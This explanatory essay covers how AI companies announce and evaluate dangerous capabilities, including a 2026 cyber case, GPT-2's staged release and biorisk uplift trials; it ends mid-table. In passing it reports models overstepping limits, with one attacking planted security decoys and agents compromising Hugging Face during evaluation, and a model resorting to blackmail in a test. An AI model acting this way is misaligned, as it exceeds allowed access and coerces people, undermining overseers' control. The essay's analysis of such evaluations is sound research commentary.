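# How AI companies announce dangerous capabilities, and how the announcements are read

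## Dangerous capability findings and how they reach the public

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Evidence that a model has such an ability is called a dangerous capability finding. Most findings come from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specific hazardous task, but some come from events outside testing. The company usually learns of a finding first and, apart from a few legal duties, decides how much to publish.

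AI companies began publishing policies on testing for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and twelve had one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The policies started as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

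### From a threat to a finding

A company starts with a threat model, meaning a plausible route from an AI system to a catastrophe. The most common threats in the policies that METR compared are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. The company then sets a capability threshold for each threat. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential.

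The help a model gives is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The amount depends on what people without the model can use instead. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for entirely new weapons suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model will show less uplift against a later baseline.

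In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

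OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that require turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but its training data may have included the answers, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws). Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped from the browser to run commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of the operating system after starting with an ordinary user's rights.

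Testers are supposed to get the most out of a model, which means giving it tools, time and many attempts. A model that succeeds once in twenty tries on average will probably fail a single trial, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent tries, and a patient attacker can also try fifty times. Companies have sometimes failed to do this kind of thorough testing. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. A success is therefore good evidence that a model has a capability, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

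Someone still has to judge whether the scores meet the threshold. The successes that OpenAI described in detail came from a handful of programs, while the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and the top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. All twelve policies had thresholds that relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's conduct could be better or worse than its score.

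When a company cannot show that a model is below a danger threshold, it may treat the model as above it. This is known as precautionary classification. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it tightened security on that basis. It declared Astra Critical more than three weeks later. Precautionary classification will probably become more common. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Headlines are much the same whether a company has shown that a model is dangerous or cannot show that it isn't, although these are quite different claims.

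All of this concerns what a model *can* do. What it *tends* to do is a separate matter, and Astra is a good illustration because the two came apart. OpenAI planted decoys in a simulated test environment to see whether a model stuck on a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable attacker, never did. (OpenAI ran these tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so the 56% does not describe ordinary use.)

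Real incidents can also count as evidence of ability. OpenAI designed the decoy test after AI agents, during an evaluation, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported in July that outside experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own limits, though the company had made no such announcement at the time.

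### The channels

The fullest public account of dangerous capability findings is usually the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. System cards are long. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, put the card for those two models at more than 200 pages and treated that as normal. That card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), explains that Fable and Mythos are one model in two forms, and that the general-use form has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity.

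A risk report covers a company's models together and assesses the overall danger they pose, including whether their benefits justify it. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, even if it has no new model to release. It publishes a redacted version and promises to acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason for it.

Blog posts come out faster and are far more widely read. OpenAI published its August post on Astra the day after it reached its conclusion. A post can also serve as marketing. Anthropic's post announcing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went directly from alignment test results to praise from early customers, and referred readers to the system card for details.

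An executive may go further in a press interview than the company would in writing, and the journalist chooses which sentence to keep. News reports also condense what companies announce. Coulton (2025), *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, gave Bloomberg's readers a headline and a few bullet points, and only the words "as though" in that headline distinguished assuming a high risk from finding one.

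AI companies share some findings with governments in private. Anthropic says it will share with policymakers the most worrying specific routes to new biological weapons, and OpenAI said that government agencies would test Astra. CIO Dive, a trade news site, noted that the European Union's code of practice for AI also requires technical documentation for officials to review. Private briefings can include details too dangerous to publish, but the public cannot tell whether companies told officials and customers the same thing.

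Securities filings are written for investors. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose risks that could hurt the business, and the law punishes misleading statements, so a filing is harder to dismiss as puffery. These rules also give the company's lawyers a reason to list every danger they can think of, so that investors can't later say they weren't warned.

Some findings leak, through an employee or a file on an unprotected server. A leaked document may be franker than the official version because nobody polished it for outsiders. But it may also be a draft full of mistakes, and someone inside the company may have leaked it on purpose.

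### Three ways to read an announcement

Whatever channel a company uses, it holds the evidence, gains from attention, and may have an honest reason for keeping the evidence to itself. Some details are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. OpenAI could not reasonably publish the two zero-days Astra had found before the software's maintainers had a chance to fix them (the convention for handling this is called coordinated disclosure). But companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic's policy lists both public safety and trade secrets among its grounds for redaction, and readers can't tell which one applies to a redacted line unless the company explains it.

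A company can announce a precise figure without giving readers enough information to interpret it. Suppose it says that its model found 1,000 software flaws, and that experts checked 100 of them and confirmed 90. The true-positive rate, the share of checked findings that are real, is 90%. Whether that rate applies to the other 900 depends on how the company chose the 100, which it may not disclose. Standards for reporting such findings are mostly proposals, and companies' practices vary considerably, as their system cards' treatment of biological risk shows.

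People interpret these announcements in one of three ways. The first is to treat an announcement as information, meaning that the company found something and is telling those who need to know. If this reading is right, one would expect announcements to follow the test results, with dull write-ups for weak results. One would also expect enough detail for an expert to check, unflattering results alongside impressive ones, corrections when the company gets something wrong, and later events that mostly support the claims.

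On the alarm reading, the company (or a faction within it) wants people worried enough to act. One would then expect it to announce findings early, on incomplete evidence, to say a lot about worst cases and models that don't exist yet, and to visit legislators. The alarm can be both sincere and correct, but someone who thinks a late warning is much worse than a false one will issue more false warnings.

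According to the marketing reading, a warning about a model's power also advertises it. A firm that says its model can break into well-defended computers is also telling potential customers that the model is very good with computers. If this reading is right, we would expect companies to time announcements to product launches and fundraising, use superlatives, give few details that would allow a comparison with a rival's cheaper model, and let restrictions lapse once they become commercially awkward. Critics and defenders of this reading debated it most fully over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

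The same announcement can advertise a model, warn about it and be accurate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, says in its first sentence that Astra is the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed, and in its second that it is the first to reach the Critical level. Both statements may well be true. Proving a commercial motive therefore does not settle whether the hazard is real. To judge that, a reader has to ask how likely the company would have been to make the same announcement if there were no hazard.

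### How much should an announcement change one's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes that question precise. To use invented numbers, suppose that before any announcement a reader thinks the probability that a hazard is real is 0.2. Suppose the company would announce the hazard with probability 0.9 if it were real, and with probability 0.3 if it were not, because of error, excess caution or salesmanship.

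Imagine 1,000 such cases. The hazard is real in 200 of them, and the company announces it in 180. It is not real in the other 800, and the company announces it anyway in 240. So a reader who sees an announcement is looking at one of 420 cases, of which 180 are real:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

After the announcement, the estimated probability that the hazard exists has roughly doubled but is still below 50%. It is a mistake to dismiss the announcement as worthless or to treat it as proof.

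Now suppose that announcing is so expensive that a company with nothing to report would do it with probability only 0.05. False announcements fall from 240 to 40, and belief that an announcement is true rises to 180 / 220, or about 0.82. Such an announcement is a costly signal, which is evidence that a claim is true because sending it would be expensive for a company whose claim was false. The idea comes from economics. Michael Spence used it in the 1970s to explain why employers might value a degree that taught nothing useful, so long as weak candidates found it harder to get.

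Expense makes an announcement more credible only if it deters companies that are wrong more than companies that are right. Suppose it deterred both by the same proportion, cutting the probability of a true announcement from 0.9 to 0.15 and that of a false one to 0.05. The ratio between them would be three to one, as it was at the start, and belief would return to 0.43.

Companies often delay or restrict a model's release when they announce a dangerous capability, but these steps are mixed evidence that the danger is real. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and paused some training for two weeks. A delay costs a company money in a fast-moving market, but it costs about as much whether or not the danger is real, and the company might need the time for other reasons. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to chosen users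 at first. Restricting access reduces sales, but the loss is smaller for a company that lacks the computing power to serve everybody or expects exclusivity to raise demand.

Independent verification, a check by people the company does not control who have enough access to contradict it, is stronger evidence for a company's claim because the company has much more to fear from it if the claim is false. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and opened a pilot with four outside groups, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

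One of the four, Apollo Research, had argued in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessors should try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Under its own terms, published in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people would work inside OpenAI for four months and could publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Without that explanation, readers could not tell whether the team had found no problems only because its search was narrow. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo's team is also studying whether models try to subvert the people overseeing them, which concerns what models tend to do rather than what they can do. For a check on what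 Astra can do, the public depends on the government agencies and safety organisations that OpenAI said would test it, and on how much of their results they publish.

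## GPT-2, 2019: the first language model held back as a risk

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, introduced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and declined to release the full version because it might be dangerous. AI companies began publishing policies on such risks more than four years later.

GPT-2 only predicted the next word of a text. After training on 8 million web pages, it could continue almost any opening for several paragraphs, in a matching style and often coherently. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. At the time, AI researchers usually published their trained models, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code.

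OpenAI said it held the model back because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". People might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to give the field more time to discuss what to publish.

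The evidence was mostly sample texts that OpenAI had picked by hand. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit and did worse on technical ones. Some of its stories described fires burning under water. The nearest thing to a test of misuse was a version trained on Amazon reviews, which could write a review to match a chosen star rating.

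Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the decision to the House intelligence committee on June 13, 2019, at a hearing on deepfakes. According to *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), staff became worried as they tried different prompts and saw the range of what the model could write. They did not know how to gather evidence about the threat systematically, and chose caution "despite being somewhat uncertain as to the threat".

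### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

OpenAI's announcement does not contain the phrase that made GPT-2 famous, "too dangerous to release". The phrase seems to have started with a Guardian headline on the day of the announcement, Hern (2019), *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators*. A day later, the Independent dropped the "may be" in Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. Nieman Lab (2019), which covers journalism, kept the "may be" but put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, as if quoting someone. The BBC's report, Lee (2019), *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI*, stayed closer to the announcement by using OpenAI's own adjective.

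Someone at OpenAI may have used the phrase in an interview, but Clark's published explanation was milder. BetaNews quoted him as saying that OpenAI had to experiment to find out what the model could do, and that many outsiders were better than OpenAI at thinking of malicious uses. His colleague David Luan was blunter, telling Wired, according to The Week, that someone with malicious intent could use the system to "generate high-quality fake news".

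Later accounts presented OpenAI's hedged decision about a possible risk as a definite finding of danger. By November the security company Sophos (2019) was describing GPT-2 as a system its creators had "initially deemed too dangerous to release". In April 2026 The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to OpenAI.

### Nine months of staged release

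In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying their effects between releases.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, to help others build detectors |
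| August | 774 million | First report on social impacts and a template for sharing agreements |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a detector |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the updated report, presents February as the first stage of this process. MIT Technology Review described the May decision as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which fits the February announcement better than the report's account does.

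OpenAI also gave four universities and institutes access to its larger models for research, under legal agreements that took a long time to negotiate. Clark told Congress that OpenAI wanted to "evangelize" both staged release and these partnerships as norms for the field. Some others took a similar approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, a model that could both write and detect fake news, and the company Hugging Face withheld some of its own models.

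By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published theirs that month, partly to show that it could be done. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that determined people could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did.

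### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. In their early work, a person used the model to generate many continuations of a New York Times article and chose the most readable. In one group, 72% of readers judged such stories credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. In the August post that released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

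The second study used no human editor. Three sizes of GPT-2 each wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each size, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant.

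Many readers couldn't follow the logic of the stories, and one complained about a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars. Several suspected "fake news", but none indicated that they thought a machine had written the stories.

OpenAI cited the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because the larger jump, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with a version OpenAI had already released before Kreps and McCain wrote up this study in October. A company that compares each model only with its previous release can take many small steps without ever deciding whether the total change is acceptable.

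GPT-2's text was harder to detect in practice than OpenAI's test results suggest. The company's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, in tests where half the samples were machine-written. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI thought a practical detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy, which would cut the false flags to 990. Further training could also make the model's text harder to detect. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%.

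Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary and produced fairly consistent propaganda. In a small trial, GROVER's detector did much worse on this text than on ordinary GPT-2 output.

OpenAI monitored public forums for misuse and found people talking about spam and phishing, but no evidence that they were building anything. The talk had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to the media attention that followed the announcement, which means the warning itself had drawn some would-be abusers to the idea. They also noted that such monitoring would miss skilled criminals and states, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

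None of these studies measured how much more a propagandist could do with a language model than by hiring writers. Solaiman and colleagues named the time and expertise that a model saves as a key consideration, but said it was unclear how to compare different models' potential for misuse.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

The announcement annoyed many specialists in language processing. The next day, Howard (2019) summed up their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate hype. The publisher Packt collected some of their tweets. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and blocking the replication that science depends on. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI because it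 had done good work, made the work look more impressive by hiding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

OpenAI had also let selected journalists try the model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained in a tweet quoted by The Next Web that reporters had seen the large version while no researchers he knew of had. Giving journalists this access is the best evidence that the announcement was marketing. They could convey how startling the samples were, but they were poorly placed to judge whether a spammer would find the samples useful. The announcement also ended with a recruitment notice. OpenAI had no language product to sell, so it gave up little by withholding the model, and its decision was only weak evidence that the danger was real.

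OpenAI's later conduct fits that reading less well. It published evidence against its own warning and then released the full model, which an organisation that only wanted its model to seem dangerous would have had little reason to do. The complaint about science was fair, but it stopped applying within about six months, when students put a comparable model online. This also weakens the case for withholding the model, since a government could do what the students did.

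Defenders of OpenAI's caution thought the precedent mattered more than the model. The online magazine The Gradient ran an open letter asking OpenAI to release GPT-2, but it also published *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent.

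Holding back GPT-2 gave OpenAI some useful practice for later models. OpenAI learned that it could not negotiate a separate contract with every outside researcher, and that it had no good way to find out what other laboratories were about to publish. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) added that testers who depend on a company for early access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral board choose the testers instead.

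### Was the warning unreasonable?

The feared flood of machine-written disinformation did not come in 2019. The delay in releasing GPT-2 probably did not prevent it, because anyone could download the full model from November and no known wave of abuse followed. GPT-2 was probably too erratic to be worth using for propaganda.

OpenAI's caution in February may still have been reasonable. It could publish the model later but could never take it back, and it did not yet know what people would do with it. In 2025 OpenAI cited GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", which it blamed on an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, objected. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that no such belief had played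 a part and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He granted that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but did not accept that anyone could have known this in advance. Both sides had an interest in the answer, because Brundage was defending his own work and OpenAI by then depended on releasing products quickly.

Brundage has the better argument about the original warning. A short delay, openly described as an experiment, was a reasonable response to an uncertain risk. But the evidence never supported the stronger claim in the headlines.

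Clark has been harder on himself. In *Import AI 375* (2024), he recalled using GPT-2 to make "some very confident claims" about AI safety and policy. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his main lesson, that people who forecast AI risks may foresee the right harms but have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. One such harm came in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a larger open model on posts from an extremist-friendly board on the forum 4chan and let it post there without revealing that it was a machine. By 2024, according to Willison, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20.

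### A precedent for doubt, and a change of method

GPT-2 is now the usual example of a false alarm. In April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a Hacker News user reposted a 2019 article titled *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. John Thickstun's column about a later warning, *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, also opens with GPT-2. The comparison has some force even against Anthropic, because three of the seven people credited with the GPT-2 announcement (Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei) later helped found it. A past false alarm is a reason to raise one's estimate of how often such people warn without cause, but it isn't evidence about what a new model can do.

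Companies mostly stopped withholding models after GPT-2, though they still worried about misuse. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, its much larger successor, through an online service. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back without receiving a copy of the model, so the company could watch for abuse, cut off offenders, add safeguards later and charge for use. Staged release offers none of that control once the model is out, and a model can leak before its planned release. In 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the model leaked 12 days later.

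Testing before launch, safeguards and system cards became standard among companies that kept control of their models, while others, such as Meta, released theirs for anyone to download. OpenAI also downgraded persuasion as a risk category in April 2025, although machine-written deception had been its main reason for holding GPT-2 back. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a mistake because language models had become much more persuasive.

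## Biological weapons risk in system cards, 2024 to 2026

None of the GPT-2 studies measured uplift. OpenAI first measured it for biological weapons in January 2024, and concluded that GPT-4, then its best model, gave "at most a mild uplift". By July 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that those models would help a novice make such a weapon. The models had improved a lot in between, but the companies had also changed how they responded to inconclusive results.

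### The GPT-4 trial

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists in the GPT-4 group used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students in that group used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

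Every participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The tasks concerned different agents so that nobody would leave with a complete plan. An outside expert, who didn't know who had used the model, marked the answers out of ten, and a second expert checked the marks.

With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. GPT-4 did not save either group time. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than 5% of the time.

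However, OpenAI used a stricter threshold for statistical significance than the usual 5%. It had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, which allow 50 comparisons. Two or three of 50 comparisons would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by luck, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. If it divided by all 50, a difference needed a p-value below 0.1% to count as significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant had it tested only that.

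Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, thought the footnote undermined the reassuring conclusion. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search their data for any significant result, whereas this study had one obvious question from the start, whether the model made people more accurate. He added that a study with 25 people in each group could not rule out an effect. He also pointed out that the biologists did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and that on one task four people with the model reached a worrying score, compared with one without it.

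Marcus was right that the correction was a poor choice, because it makes real effects harder to detect. OpenAI wanted a tripwire, and it wrote in the same post that missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm. His other numbers are weaker evidence. If the model made no difference and five of the 50 biologists were going to reach the worrying score anyway, chance would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The five tasks also aren't independent, like the coin tosses he compared them to, because the same people did all of them and a group with slightly better biologists would tend to lead on each.

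Even a statistically significant result would not have shown whether an increase of 0.88 points matters. OpenAI said it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous, and the trial tested only whether people could find information, not whether they could use it in a laboratory. The headlines mentioned little of this. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the result good news, "sort of". The research institute RAND had made a stronger claim that month, announcing that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought both organisations might have overstated their results.

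### How the system card grew

OpenAI published the GPT-4 trial as a separate study, but results like these now usually appear in system cards. The system card grew out of the model card, a short document on a model's intended use and limits that researchers proposed in 2019. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-4 card with helping to establish the new form. That card relied mostly on examples of harmful output and descriptions of what OpenAI had done about them. The GPT-4o card, a year later, had a scorecard with a risk rating for each kind of danger. In its o1 card, OpenAI warned that its test results were only a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs might reveal more ability.

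By May 2025, when Anthropic published a 124-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, companies had come to use system cards to justify releasing their models. Samadi judges such documents by whether an outsider can follow the argument from test result to threshold to decision. The biology chapters of 2025 are hard to judge by this standard because the companies made decisions without settling the facts.

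### "Unable to rule out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections it had never used before. It said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that it did not. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. The longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explains that the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons and that vetted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model.

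The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial that Anthropic described in the system card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Most press coverage of the card concerned a different test, in which the model resorted to blackmail.

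| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, below the lower threshold, and every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless thought the ratio was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger, which was the right decision with so few people. Anthropic did not explain what its ± figures mean, but if they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.5.

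The other results were mixed. On two long virology exercises, Anthropic took a score below 50% to rule out the dangerous ability and a score above 80% to rule it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's specialists found that the model substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". OpenAI activated the safeguards that go with the rating.

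Both were precautionary classifications, which commit a company to certain safeguards. They do not mean that a novice has made anything dangerous with the model's help, or that the company thinks a novice probably could. They do not give a rough probability either, since a company could honestly write "we cannot rule it out" whether it put the chance at 5% or 60%.

Whether a company uses the phrase also depends on which tests it has. A rule-out test is easy, so a model that fails it almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, but passing it proves little. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it is strong evidence of danger. Anthropic explained that it had put rule-out tests first, and that rule-in tests are much harder to run because they typically need human trials. A company that relies on rule-out tests can no longer reassure people once its models pass them, even if the models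 are still far from being able to help a real attacker.

The burden of proof had also moved, from showing that a model was dangerous to showing that it was safe. In 2024, OpenAI ran a trial too small to detect anything but a very large effect and reported mild uplift at most. In 2025, Anthropic ran a smaller trial and tightened its safeguards even though the result was within its own safety limit. Anthropic's approach makes more sense when a mistake could be catastrophic.

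Anthropic's announcement was rather restrained as advertising. The company said on the same day that Sonnet 4, its other new model, did not need the protections, and the classifiers used computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate users. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company was unsure about the risk but had not ruled it out. The press was less careful with OpenAI's wording. Semafor's headline was *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), though the report's first sentence said only that the model "might" do so. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised OpenAI's rating in *Risky Business* because the company had not waited for definitive evidence.

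### Did the results support the conclusions?

Critics of the 2025 cards mostly accepted the precautions but doubted companies' reassurances about other models. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, judged Anthropic's caution over Opus 4 largely justified. They also found that benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) made up roughly 40% to 80% of companies' biology tests. Human trials were much rarer. *Indicator Human uplift trials*, the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven companies, listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, so it evidently excluded OpenAI's 2024 trial.

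Companies left many thresholds unexplained. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its o3 model was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. The model matched or beat human experts on several of the published biology tests, yet OpenAI did not explain what kept it below the High threshold. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology exercises, within the range where the company's rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic stressed that the model was below the upper threshold.

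No model could have reached Anthropic's upper limit for the uplift trial, which was five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high. The LessWrong review *Claude 4 You* prints what appears to be Anthropic's reply, that the company measured uplift in several ways and knew this one was "a bit weird in the way it caps out". This is a fair defense of the overall judgment, but it concedes that the limit could never have triggered.

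Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model's results on six multiple-choice biology tests but no human scores to compare them with. It concluded that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the crucial stages. Readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought that even an expert-level model would be safe.

Scores also depended heavily on elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. When Google DeepMind recalculated its result on a test of AI research to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. The number of attempts allowed affects biology scores too.

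Anthropic wrote that it kept some biology thresholds and results private because they were sensitive, and that it gave its outside testers the full assessment. Sensitivity can justify withholding the questions, but hardly the number of people who took the test.

### The STREAM standard, applied to one test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* what a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain. They consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies, and settled on 28 items, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. A company may leave out dangerous details without penalty if it gives them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report. The score covers only the reporting, so a report on a bad test can score well if it makes the test's faults visible.

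The table below applies STREAM to a passage in the Opus 4 card about 33 questions on biological weapons. The last five items concern the report's overall interpretation, so the table draws on the card's whole biology section for those.

| STREAM item | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
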